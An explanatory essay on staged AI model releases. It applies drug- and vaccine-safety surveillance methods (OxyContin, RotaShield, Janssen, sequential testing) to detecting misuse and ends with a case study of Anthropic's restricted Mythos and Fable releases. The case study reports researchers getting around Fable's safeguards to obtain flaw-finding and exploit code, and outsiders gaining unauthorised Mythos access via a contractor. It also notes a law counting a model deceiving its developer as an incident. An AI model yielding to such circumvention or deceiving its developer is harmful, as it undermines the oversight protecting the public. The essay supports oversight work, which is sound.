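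Ten years after the change, the FDA's outside advisers reviewed the evidence and voted 20 to 7 that the new tablet had "meaningfully reduced" snorting and injecting, according to Fierce Pharma's *Purdue Pharma's reformulated OxyContin may not curb opioid abuse, FDA panel says*. But people could still swallow the tablets to get high, and most of the advisers did not think the change had reduced overall opioid abuse or overdoses, The Hospitalist (2020) reported.

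The advisers asked for clarity about what counted as a "meaningful reduction" in the question put to them, according to Pink Sheet's *OxyContin Abuse-Deterrent Postmarketing Data Are In. Now What?* Doctors' prescribing habits had changed over the same years, and Florida had closed clinics that sold opioids freely, so abuse might have fallen without the new tablet. A study of insurance records found no demonstrable drop in overdoses. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter, quotes the FDA's reviewers as finding it "unclear" whether the tablet had prevented overdoses or had a net benefit for public health.

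An AI developer that tightens its safeguards could easily get the same result. Its own records might show a 75% fall in attempted fraud while the fraudsters carried on with a competitor's model. To find out whether fraud had fallen overall, somebody would have to count frauds committed with any model.

### Comparing shares of reports

Outside reports about AI models seldom come with a count of users. When drug researchers don't know how many people use a product, they use disproportionality analysis, which compares the share of the product's reports that concern one harm with the same share for all other products.

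Suppose an organisation collects complaints about AI models, and sorts them like this:

| | Reports of fraud | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| All other models | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Fraud makes up 20% of the reports about the new model and 5% of the reports about the others, so the proportional reporting ratio is 20/5, or 4. Allowing for chance, the plausible range for the ratio is about 2.5 to 6.4. Su, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome*, set out a common rule under which such a result counts as a signal if there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and the chi-square score is at least 4. The chi-square score measures how far the numbers depart from what chance would produce, and in this example it is about 34.

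The ratio doesn't mean that the new model's users are four times as likely to commit fraud. If the new model has 10 million users and the others have 5 million between them, the new model has 2 fraud reports per million users and the others have 10. Its rate is then a fifth of theirs, although the ratio is still 4.

Unrelated complaints also change the ratio. If 300 people complain that the new model flatters them, its 20 fraud reports become 5% of its 400 reports, and the ratio falls to 1. This happened with COVID-19 vaccines, which account for 81% of the entries that Su and colleagues analysed from 21 years of the US vaccine database. Researchers had already linked one of the vaccines, Janssen's, to Guillain–Barré syndrome, the nerve disease discussed earlier. But none of the COVID-19 vaccines produced a signal for it by all four of the study's methods, because so many people had reported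 other symptoms.

Nobody knows what share of these signals are real. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, followed up 56 suspected new side effects of 24 drugs that researchers had reported based on such ratios. They found no study that confirmed any of the suspected effects, mostly because hardly anyone had tested them. One later study tested the suspicion that certain antiviral drugs cause miscarriages and found no link between the drugs and bad birth outcomes.

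Loke and colleagues also describe two checks of the method, which reached different conclusions. One compared ratios for 125 side effects with the results of systematic reviews and found only a weak correlation. The other found good agreement with observational studies, but it looked at 15 side effects that were so well established that European regulators had already acted on them. I would use a high ratio to decide which suspicion to investigate first, but I would not put the number 4 in a headline. It is easy to calculate hundreds of ratios, and a few will look alarming by chance.

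### Starting from the crime

A case-control study starts with the harm and looks back for possible causes. When researchers investigated the rotavirus vaccine that was withdrawn in 1999, they identified babies who had suffered the bowel disorder, found similar babies who hadn't, and checked how many in each group had been vaccinated. The method suits rare harms because researchers don't have to follow 100,000 people and wait for a handful of cases.

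For AI misuse, the cases would be crimes that police or a company's security team had investigated well enough to know which software the criminal used. Suppose investigators examine 200 people who committed invoice fraud and find that 30 had used a particular model in the month before. Researchers then recruit 400 controls, of whom 20 had used it in a comparable month. The odds of having used the model are 30 to 170 among the fraudsters and 20 to 380 among the controls. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 3.4, with a plausible range of 1.9 to 6.1. When the crime is rare, this ratio approximates how many times more likely a user of the model is to commit it than a non-user.

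Choosing the controls is difficult. They should be people who would have appeared among the cases if they had committed the crime, which means living in the same places and having similar skills and access to the model. If the fraudsters are young programmers and the controls are retired teachers, the study will make nearly every AI model look dangerous. Researchers can partly check for this by asking both groups about several models. If the fraudsters are three times as likely to have used each one, they are probably just heavier users of AI.

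The study would also need reliable evidence of which models people used. Fraudsters may lie about this, and controls may not remember. Investigators can examine a fraudster's seized laptop, but they will rarely have a control's laptop to compare it with. They may also search harder for AI use when a crime looks sophisticated. The results apply to criminals who get caught, who may use different tools from those who don't. A developer could not learn from even a good study how many of its users commit fraud, because the researchers decided how many fraudsters to include.

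### Incident databases and users' reports

The AI Incident Database is the best-known public collection of harms linked to AI. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Anyone can submit an incident, but most come from the news, so the database mainly shows what journalists have noticed.

Abraham and colleagues tested the database on self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days. The monthly number of incidents in the database barely correlated with the number of collisions in the state's records (0.12, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Allowing for late news stories improved the match little. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months compared, although the state recorded at least one collision every month.

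The test is somewhat unfair because the state's records should include accidents as minor as a scraped bumper, which seldom make the news. But the news seldom reports invoice fraud as an AI story either. Abraham and colleagues recommend treating a category with no recorded incidents as "absence of evidence" and combining the database with expert knowledge of how widely people use a technology.

Users' reports could fill some of the gap. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose systems in which anyone affected by a particular AI product can report a bad experience and an administrator looks for patterns in the reports. They know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use. Informal complaints have sometimes been enough to make a developer act. After an update to ChatGPT in April 2025, users posted so many examples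 of it flattering them and endorsing dangerous ideas that OpenAI withdrew the update in about a week.

That problem was easy to report, because users saw it themselves and had no reason to hide it. A fraudster won't complain that the model helped him, and his victims usually can't name the model. Reporting schemes are therefore likely to work better for accidents and bad answers than for deliberate misuse, unless banks and security companies also take part. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) points out that private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems behave after release.

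### What companies must report, and what they share

Companies share some of this information with each other. In 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. They can report misuse before it has hurt anyone, so this is the most promising existing channel for early warnings. But sharing is voluntary, and outsiders can't tell whether a month without reports means that there was no misuse or that nobody reported it.

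Governments have begun to require AI developers to report incidents, mostly disasters. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights.

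A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines for the first report: 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach such as theft of the model, 10 for a death, and 15 for most other serious harms. These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved, so no deadline applies to a fraud that nobody connects with a model.

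California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state must also give the public a way to report such incidents.

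The definition is narrow and covers misuse chiefly when it leads to a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The model must also have played a particular part, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack that did over $1 billion of damage might therefore fall outside the definition if a gang directed each step. Theft of a model counts if it results in death or injury. The only kind of incident that counts without harm is a model deceiving its own developer, which isn't misuse by a person.

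New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's definitions but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred.

| Channel | Who reports | What | How fast | Does misuse without proven harm count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, mostly from news stories | Alleged harms and near misses | No deadline | Sometimes |
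| Users' reporting schemes | Users and others affected | Bad experiences with one product | No deadline | Yes, in principle |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Vulnerabilities, threats, capabilities | Voluntary | Yes |
| EU rules | Providers of the most powerful models | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code | Generally no, apart from serious security breaches |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | No |
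| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Much the same as California | 72 hours | No |

The fraudster who took money from two companies would probably appear in none of the government records. California and New York would require a loss of over $1 billion. The EU requires "serious harm" to property without naming a sum, but this fraud is unlikely to qualify. A chemist who obtained usable instructions for a nerve agent and was arrested before making it would also fall outside the two state laws, although most people would want to know about the case. A developer could therefore truthfully say it has had no reportable incidents even if people had misused the released model a good deal.

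### Why a small first stage leaves little trace

Outside sources pick up only a small share of misuse cases, and a first stage produces few cases. Suppose one account in 1,000 commits a fraud with the model, and 1% of those frauds appear in an outside report that names the model. With 10,000 accounts, there are 10 fraudsters and an average of 0.1 reports, so the chance of seeing no report is about 90%. With 10 million accounts, the same rates produce 10,000 fraudsters and about 100 reports.

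New drugs have this problem even after years on the market. *Postmarketing Analysis of Misuse, Abuse, and Diversion of Xtampza ER* covers the first three years of an extended-release opioid designed to resist abuse. Pharmacies dispensed about 604,000 prescriptions for it, compared with 7.7 million for OxyContin. If people had abused it at the rate poison centres recorded for extended-release opioids in late 2015, the centres would have recorded only about 17 cases in the three years, too few to show much when divided by region or month.

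The other methods work no better. A signal for fraud usually requires at least three reports of it, so a model with four outside reports, only one of them about fraud, can't meet that minimum. If only one potential fraudster in 1,000 has access to the new model, a case-control study of 200 investigated frauds would include an average of 0.2 people who used it. Even if the model tripled the risk, the average would be 0.6, so the study would probably find no users.

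The legal deadlines are also too long for the shortest releases, such as the 13-day previews of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon. A developer that discovered a reportable incident on the first day of such a preview could have reported it two days after opening the model to the public and still met California's 15-day deadline, as long as the incident posed no imminent danger.

A developer can still use the first stage to prepare. Severtson and colleagues could measure the fall in OxyContin abuse because RADARS had been collecting data for years before the tablet changed. In the same way, a developer could agree on definitions with banks, police and other AI companies before widening access, and ask them to begin counting frauds and recording which models the fraudsters used. These counts would provide a baseline for judging what happened after 10 million people got the new model, though they would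 show almost nothing about the model during the first stage.

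## Deciding when to widen, hold or withdraw access

A developer collects evidence about misuse to decide whether to admit more users, hold the number steady, or withdraw access. Vaccine regulators make similar decisions, usually before the evidence is complete. In 1999, US officials had to decide what to do about RotaShield, the rotavirus vaccine whose failure later led to the very large RotaTeq trial.

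### RotaShield

The FDA licensed RotaShield on 31 August 1998. In the trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated babies and 1 of 4,633 in the comparison groups had suffered intussusception, the bowel disorder described earlier. That difference could easily have arisen by chance. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, a 1999 report from the US public health agency, notes that three of the five vaccinated babies fell ill within about a week of a dose. The vaccine turned out to cause roughly one extra case per 10,000 babies, so trials of this size would contain about one extra case on average, too few to settle whether the vaccine was responsible.

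Officials did prepare for the possibility. They had intussusception listed on the package insert as a possible reaction and recommended monitoring for it. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, a search term for it was added to VAERS, the national database of reports of adverse events after vaccination. The FDA also required the manufacturer, Wyeth, to pay for a safety study at Northern California Kaiser Permanente, a large healthcare organisation.

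VAERS received ten reports of intussusception after RotaShield between 18 December 1998 and 2 June 1999. In the previous eight years it had received four for all other vaccines, according to *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. By early July there were 15 reports for RotaShield.

Fifteen reports were not clearly more than coincidence would produce. Wyeth estimated that doctors had given 1.5 million doses by 1 June, and at the normal rate of the disorder, 14 to 16 babies would develop it by coincidence in the week after a dose. VAERS had only 11 such reports. But many doctors never report cases, so CDC turned to two places with more complete records, though neither gave a conclusive result. At Kaiser, the rate in the week after a dose was 5.7 times the usual rate, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 50. In Minnesota, five vaccinated babies had developed the disorder,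 all within two weeks of a dose.

CDC nevertheless recommended on 16 July that doctors postpone the vaccine until November. Evidence from three separate sources was consistent, better data would arrive within months, and the winter rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country. A pause in July would therefore do little harm.

Two larger studies confirmed the danger. One compared 429 babies who had the disorder with 1,763 who did not, and found that vaccinated babies were 37 times as likely to develop it three to seven days after their first dose. The other followed 463,277 children and put the figure at 30 times. Together they put the extra risk at one case per 5,000 to 11,000 vaccinated babies. By the end of the year, VAERS had 112 reports of babies who had fallen ill before mid-August, so publicity had probably prompted people to report many earlier cases.

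Wyeth withdrew RotaShield in October. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* reports that the expert committee that advises CDC on vaccines withdrew its recommendation on 22 October. *The Rotavirus Vaccine Story* (Glass, Tate and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 600,000 children had received the vaccine in nine months. At the estimated rates, the vaccine caused an obstruction in between 55 and 120 of them.

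### Was withdrawal a mistake?

Rotavirus was also dangerous. The National Research Council and Institute of Medicine's *A Risk-Characterization Framework for Decision-Making at the Food and Drug Administration* (2011) used the data available in 1999 to estimate how each choice would have affected the United States.

| Per year in the United States | Keep RotaShield | Withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from rotavirus | 10 | 30 |
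| Deaths caused by the vaccine | 5 or 6 | 0 |
| Children with severe illness from either cause | 18,300 | 55,000 |

The committee offered these estimates as an illustration, and the ranges are wide (from 6.5 to 24 total deaths with the vaccine and from 20 to 40 without it). The estimates also assume that about three-quarters of parents would have accepted a vaccine known to cause bowel obstruction in some babies. Officials doubted that the public would accept the risk so readily. *The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* (2012), which draws on meeting transcripts and interviews with former officials, concludes that their concern for public confidence in all vaccines did much to shape the decision.

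The larger dispute is over how withdrawing RotaShield affected children in other countries. CDC warned in October 1999 that the decision might not suit countries where rotavirus killed far more children. But no other country then adopted the vaccine, and the FDA did not license another rotavirus vaccine until 2006. Bhan and Green (2011), in *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, call the withdrawal prudent for the United States but say that the failure to test and use RotaShield in poorer countries may have led to millions of deaths.

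"Millions" is probably too high. Rotavirus killed about 500,000 children a year in Africa and Asia, and the later vaccines prevented roughly 50% to 64% of severe cases in trials there. If RotaShield had worked as well and every child had received it from the start, it would have saved about two million lives in seven years. But Bhan and Green themselves report that no low-income country had adopted either of the later vaccines by July 2011, although the FDA had licensed one in 2006 and the other in 2008. The loss was likely much smaller than two million, though it could have been far larger than any harm the withdrawal prevented.

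### The Janssen pause

On 13 April 2021, after more than 6.8 million doses of Janssen's COVID-19 vaccine had been given, CDC and FDA (2021) announced that they were reviewing six cases of a rare illness among recipients and recommended a pause. The patients had blood clots in the veins that drain the brain, together with a shortage of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. This combination is so unusual that six cases were enough for a pause, whereas fifteen bowel obstructions had left officials unsure about RotaShield because babies also get them without the vaccine.

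The pause lasted ten days. By then there were 15 confirmed cases among 7.98 million doses, and three patients had died. MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, describe a CDC model in which resuming vaccination would prevent 586 to 1,435 COVID-19 deaths over six months, with 26 expected cases of the clotting illness. The committee voted 10 to 4 to resume, with a warning. But even a short pause did harm, as the share of people willing to take this vaccine fell from 49% to 19%.

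The first cases also gave a misleading picture of who was at risk. Thirteen of the first 15 patients were women aged 18 to 49, but by the end of August, women in that age group made up only 26 of the 54 patients, according to *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Oliver, Wallace and colleagues, 2022). Eight of the 54 had died. In December, when other vaccines were plentiful, the committee voted unanimously to recommend them over Janssen's, though it still judged Janssen's better than no vaccine. An AI developer should likewise compare a new model with the one its users already have, because users lose little from a pause if the older model does most jobs nearly as well.

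### Checking again and again

The more often a developer checks for misuse, the more likely it is to get a false alarm. Suppose the true rate never changes, and each week the developer applies an ordinary 5% significance test to that week's new cases. After 20 weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Testing the running total instead lowers this chance, because successive totals share most of their cases, but 20 evenly spaced checks still give at least one false alarm about 25% of the time when cases are numerous.

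Vaccine researchers solve this with a sequential test, which sets one threshold for the whole period of monitoring. If c is the number of cases so far and μ is the number expected without any extra risk, the test statistic is

c·ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is the logarithm of a ratio between two probabilities: the chance of seeing c cases if c was the number to expect, divided by the chance if μ was. The statistic is zero when the count matches expectations and grows as cases pile up. Researchers also treat it as zero when there are fewer cases than expected, since they are looking only for an increase.

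The threshold depends on how long they plan to watch. If they will stop when the expected count reaches 1, a threshold of 2.85 keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5%, however often they check. For the same 5% chance, the threshold is 3.16 if they will stop at 3 and 3.47 if they will stop at 10.

For example, if doctors in Minnesota gave 85% of the 62,916 doses that Wyeth distributed there, babies received about 53,500 doses. One week of observation after each dose adds up to about 1,025 years. In New York, 51 babies per 100,000 went to hospital with the disorder each year before the vaccine. At that rate, we would expect 0.523 cases in Minnesota during those weeks, but there were three. The statistic is 3·ln(3/0.523) − (3 − 0.523) = 5.24 − 2.48 = 2.76, just short of 2.85.

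With a two-week window, there would be five cases against 1.05 expected, and the statistic would be about 3.9, well past the threshold. But the researchers must choose the window beforehand. Picking it after seeing that all five cases fall inside it would make the test invalid, because some window will nearly always appear to show an excess. They must also allow for missed cases. If the 11 early reports in VAERS go into the formula with 14 to 16 expected, the statistic is zero even though the vaccine was dangerous, because the database was missing about half the cases.

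### A release in three stages

Suppose a developer plans to admit 1,000 accounts, then 10,000, then 100,000, and finally 10 million, and will tolerate misuse by one account in 10,000. If misuse occurred at that rate and detection were perfect, the first stage would have a 10% chance of revealing at least one case, the second 63%, and the third almost 100%. The developer should expect a clean first stage whether or not the rate is tolerable, so that result can justify very little.

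Real monitoring is weaker. The next table assumes that the developer finds 60% of detectable cases (s = 0.6), that half of all cases take more than six months to become detectable, and that everyone in each group joins on the group's first day. It also assumes that early users resemble later ones (r = 1), which requires the developer to admit some ordinary applicants.

| Stage | Chance of finding a case at the tolerable rate | Upper limit if clean | Misusing accounts that limit allows in the next group |
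|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 accounts for four weeks | 0.6% | 5% | 500 of 10,000 |
| 10,000 accounts for two months | 11% | 0.25% | 250 of 100,000 |
| 100,000 accounts for six months | 95% | 0.01% | 1,000 of 10 million |

Only the third stage can show that the rate is tolerable. The earlier stages are still useful because each limits the damage the next can do. If the developer went straight from 1,000 accounts to 10 million, a clean record from the first 1,000 would be compatible with 500,000 accounts misusing the model.

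The developer should write down its rules, including what counts as a case, before the first account opens:

| Rule | What the developer commits to |
|---|---|
| Case definition | An account that got usable help with fraud or a break-in, as judged by two reviewers who don't know the running total |
| Waiting time | Four weeks, two months and six months, each counted from the day the last account in the group joins |
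| Evidence to widen after the first two stages | Monitoring finds at least 17 of 20 planted cases, and engineers fix a test jailbreak within a day |
| Evidence to widen after the third stage | An upper limit of 0.01% or less |
| Evidence to stop | The sequential test passes its threshold, or the model gives anyone real help with a weapon that could kill thousands |

If the monitoring finds 17 of the 20 planted cases, the lower limit on s would be about 66%, a little above what the plan assumes. If it finds only 10, the developer should repair the monitoring before admitting anyone else, however little misuse has been found during the stage.

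For the third stage, the expected count in the sequential test is the number of cases the developer would find if misuse occurred at the tolerable rate. That number grows to 3 by the end of the six months, so the threshold is 3.16. Four confirmed cases would trigger a stop when 0.5 were expected, five when 1 was expected, and nine at the end, when 3 were expected.

If there are one to eight cases, the developer should usually hold access where it is. After one case, the upper limit on the misuse rate is about 0.016%, which is too high to widen access yet. The developer could keep observing the same accounts for about seven and a half more months, or search the old logs again with tools that find 95% of cases instead of 60%, though it would have to tighten the final limit slightly because it had looked twice. After eight cases, the best estimate is 0.027%, nearly three times the tolerable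 rate, but the count is still below the alarm threshold. A threshold that prevents false alarms is slow to detect moderate misuse, so a developer more worried about missing misuse than about stopping needlessly should choose a lower one.

Holding access also requires less proof than withdrawing it. CDC suspended RotaShield on suggestive evidence because a few months without it would do little harm, and waited for the results of the larger studies before making a permanent decision. A developer can do the same by letting any two reviewers freeze new admissions for a week, but withdrawing access only when an alarm is confirmed. People whose bonuses don't depend on the launch should make the final decision, much as an independent board monitored the RotaTeq trial.

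### What economic models recommend

A first stage can be worthwhile even if it reveals nothing about users, because it gives defenders time. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, models this with one bank and one attacker. Both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs each flaw it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. During a "defensive window", only the bank has the AI model. How hard the bank works in that time depends on its liability, the share of the harm it must pay for.

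It can be best to make the bank liable for only part of the harm, even with a window. An attacker who expects the flaws to disappear will hurry, so extra spending on defence can cost more than the harm it prevents. As the window lengthens, the best level of liability stays the same or rises, because the bank can respond to the stronger incentive while the attacker is still locked out. With a long enough window, full liability is best. But a longer window also makes everyone else wait for the model, and their losses can make a shorter window with partial liability the better choice.

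The best policy may be to withhold the model, stage its release or release it immediately, depending on how these costs compare. As a simplified example that leaves out liability and the attacker's hurry, suppose immediate release would cause $10 million of expected harm, and each week of early access lets the bank remove a fifth of the remaining harm. The first week prevents $2 million of harm, the second $1.6 million, and the seventh about $0.5 million. If each week of delay costs the public $500,000, the bank should get seven weeks of early access. If delay costs more than $2 million a week, immediate release is better. Withholding makes sense when preparation barely reduces the harm and the harm exceeds everything the public would gain.

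Gans finds that when the public values the model more, the window can be shorter and liability weaker. When both sides become better at finding flaws, staging is the best choice in more situations, though not necessarily with a longer window. These conclusions apply when the bank starts with little exposure to attack, so they may not hold for a hospital running 20-year-old software with many security flaws.

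The model also assumes that the bank repairs the flaws it finds. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that repairs are slow in practice, because organisations must test each change to avoid disrupting their operations. If the stage ends after defenders have found the flaws but before they have fixed them, attackers may be able to find the same flaws while many are still unrepaired. The developer could ask its partners how many of the flaws they have repaired and base the length of the stage on that.

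*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) adds the AI company as a third player. The company first commits to a release policy, and then a defender and an attacker respond, each with abilities that depend on that policy. Because the company has its own economic interests, it may cut the window short if a rival launches, even when the bank and the public would be better off if it waited.

### The case against long stages

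Every week of restricted access holds back people who would use the model to write software or study a disease, and others who need it for defence. A big bank may be on the developer's list, but a small-town hospital with one computer technician probably isn't, and it will get the model on the same day as its attackers. CEPA, a policy institute, warns that premature regulation may delay defenders' access to the best models, and argues that sophisticated attackers will eventually have capable ones whatever the rules are.

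*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, argues more broadly that delaying a public release widens the gap between what insiders have and what everyone else has, because the company's own staff keep using the model, including to build its successor. As a result, it argues, a few people gain power and society has less chance to understand what is coming. The essay criticises Anthropic for keeping Claude Mythos from the public for months, and says that sharing a model with selected partners loses most of the benefits of a public release. It recommends delaying public access only if the company also slows development and its own use of the model.

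The essay accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. Delay might even be the best policy against catastrophic misuse for some years, if companies had the discipline to keep defenders well ahead. Public release also helps rival companies speed up their own AI research. The author tentatively thinks the benefits of public release still outweigh these drawbacks. For a developer worried mainly about fraud and hacking in the next few months, the essay therefore supports, on balance, a short stage of limited access.

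Defenders' lack of tools is a reason to give more defenders access sooner. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* proposes public funding for defensive AI tools and priority access to research infrastructure for the people who build them. A developer could also give the model to companies that maintain software for thousands of hospitals, so that hospital technicians receive repaired programs without needing the model themselves. These measures do less to address the worry about power, because the developer still chooses who gets access.

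The arithmetic above is also a reason not to keep a small stage open for long. Even if a developer monitored 1,000 accounts perfectly until every case had surfaced, the upper limit would stay at 0.3%. After the first month or so, extra time mostly benefits defenders. If they have finished their repairs and the monitoring has passed its tests, the developer should either widen access or name the specific danger it is still waiting to resolve.

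### What a developer can take back

The CDC could largely end the harm from RotaShield by stopping vaccination, because the extra risk was concentrated in the first week or two after a dose. Children who had received the vaccine earlier and stayed well were no longer in danger. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can act even faster, closing accounts, switching off the hacking functions or returning everyone to the older model within hours.

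Withdrawing access doesn't undo what the model has already helped someone to make, such as malware or a list of a company's weak points. The developer also can't respond to misuse until it is detected, so if misuse takes six months to surface, there may be six months of it to deal with. Withdrawal becomes harder as access widens. Closing 1,000 accounts inconveniences some security teams, but closing 10 million could shut down businesses that have built their products on the model. The developer will therefore demand stronger evidence before withdrawing access just when misuse can do the most damage. It should agree in advance on a fallback, such as an older model that customers can switch to.

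None of this works once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with suitable hardware can copy the files, run them privately and train the safeguards away. The developer can delete its own copy and ask websites to do the same, but it can't delete the copies on other people's computers and has no logs of how they are used. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* notes that open developers have no custody of their models, and argues that rules designed around closed models treat open developers unfairly. That may be so, but the lack of custody also makes a mistaken release permanent. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes and could have withheld the largest, but by then it had no way to recall the other three.

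A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can first run the model on its own servers. But a clean record from that stage would apply only to a version with safeguards and monitoring, and people who download the weights can remove both. Before publishing, the developer should have testers retrain the model to remove its refusals, give them the best tools available, and see how much harm the model can help with. It should also allow for better tools in later years, because the published model will still be available then.

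## Worked case: the restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic kept its Mythos models restricted for months, whereas the previews of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon lasted 13 days. It has also made a public statement about the misuse it found on them, so an outsider can apply the earlier calculations to a real claim.

### Who had access, and when

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public and instead gave access to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing widely used software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 150 more organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare, were to join from 2 June, across more than 15 countries. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before using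 the model.

On 9 June, Anthropic launched two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was available to everyone. Its classifiers screened for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means covertly using a model's answers to train a rival. When they flagged a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered it instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with the hacking safeguards lifted, and only Glasswing partners could use it at first.

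Anthropic suspended access to both models within three days. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had barred all foreign nationals from using them. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that much weaker models could do the same. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of the research and also saw no risk that other public models don't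 pose.

The government let a small group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day with a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time.

| From (2026) | Model | Who could use it | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | Anthropic chose the users |
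| June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations | Anthropic chose the users and set security requirements |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Everyone | Classifiers pass risky requests to an older model |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners | Anthropic chose the users |
| 21 August | Mythos 5, inside Claude Security | Business customers on the Enterprise plan | Customers get a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but can't prompt the model |
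| 6 October | Mythos 5.1 | Security professionals who pass vetting | Vetting, with three tiers of access |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Everyone | Classifiers that block less often than before |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations in security or biomedical research | Vetting |

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains the reasoning behind the August step. A malicious user can steer a model by talking to it directly, but can do much less with a tool that only returns repairs for a piece of code. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the October step, which gave more people direct access. In return, they accept closer monitoring, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Anthropic kept the same division in *Introducing Claude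 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), with Fable available to everyone and Mythos by application.

### The September statement

Anthropic published its latest misuse report on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to its introduction, none of the cases involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, apart from one case of illicit distillation. The section on hacking is broader: "no malicious activity was found on Claude Fable or Mythos".

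The sentence in the introduction covers only the cases that Anthropic selected for the report, so it would still be true if the company had caught a dozen petty fraudsters using Fable and left them out. The sentence in the hacking section may mean only that none of the hackers in the case studies used the two models, since it appears in the middle of a description of those cases, although its wording seems to cover everything the company found.

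Even on the broader reading, the sentence's meaning depends on what Anthropic counts as malicious activity. If blocked requests count, it means that nobody was caught trying to misuse the model, but if only successful misuse counts, there could have been thousands of failed attempts.

Anthropic also mentions safeguards that greatly reduce the ability to do harmful hacking tasks. These would help explain a clean record for Fable, but they are a poor explanation for Mythos 5, which the company had described in June as having those safeguards lifted. If nobody misused Mythos, the more likely reasons are that Anthropic chose the users carefully and that their employers supervised them.

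The distillation case almost certainly involved Fable, because The Next Web says the Chinese laboratories in the report all targeted publicly available models. Anthropic lists distillation as one of seven areas of harm, so by Anthropic's own definition Fable has at least one recorded case, and only Mythos has none.

The report covers about nine months, but Mythos Preview had been out for less than five of them and Fable for about nine weeks.

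### The outsiders who got in

On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) summarises the story. The group shared information about unreleased AI models in a private online channel, and someone at an Anthropic contractor seems to have helped them. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and reportedly said they were motivated by curiosity. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that the group had reportedly used the model continuously without attacking anyone, and still had access when the story appeared.

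Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. It said it had no evidence of any effect on its own core systems or of access beyond that vendor. The launch-day start, the two weeks of use and the contractor's role come from Bloomberg's reporting. Most of the evidence that the group did no harm seems to come from the group itself.

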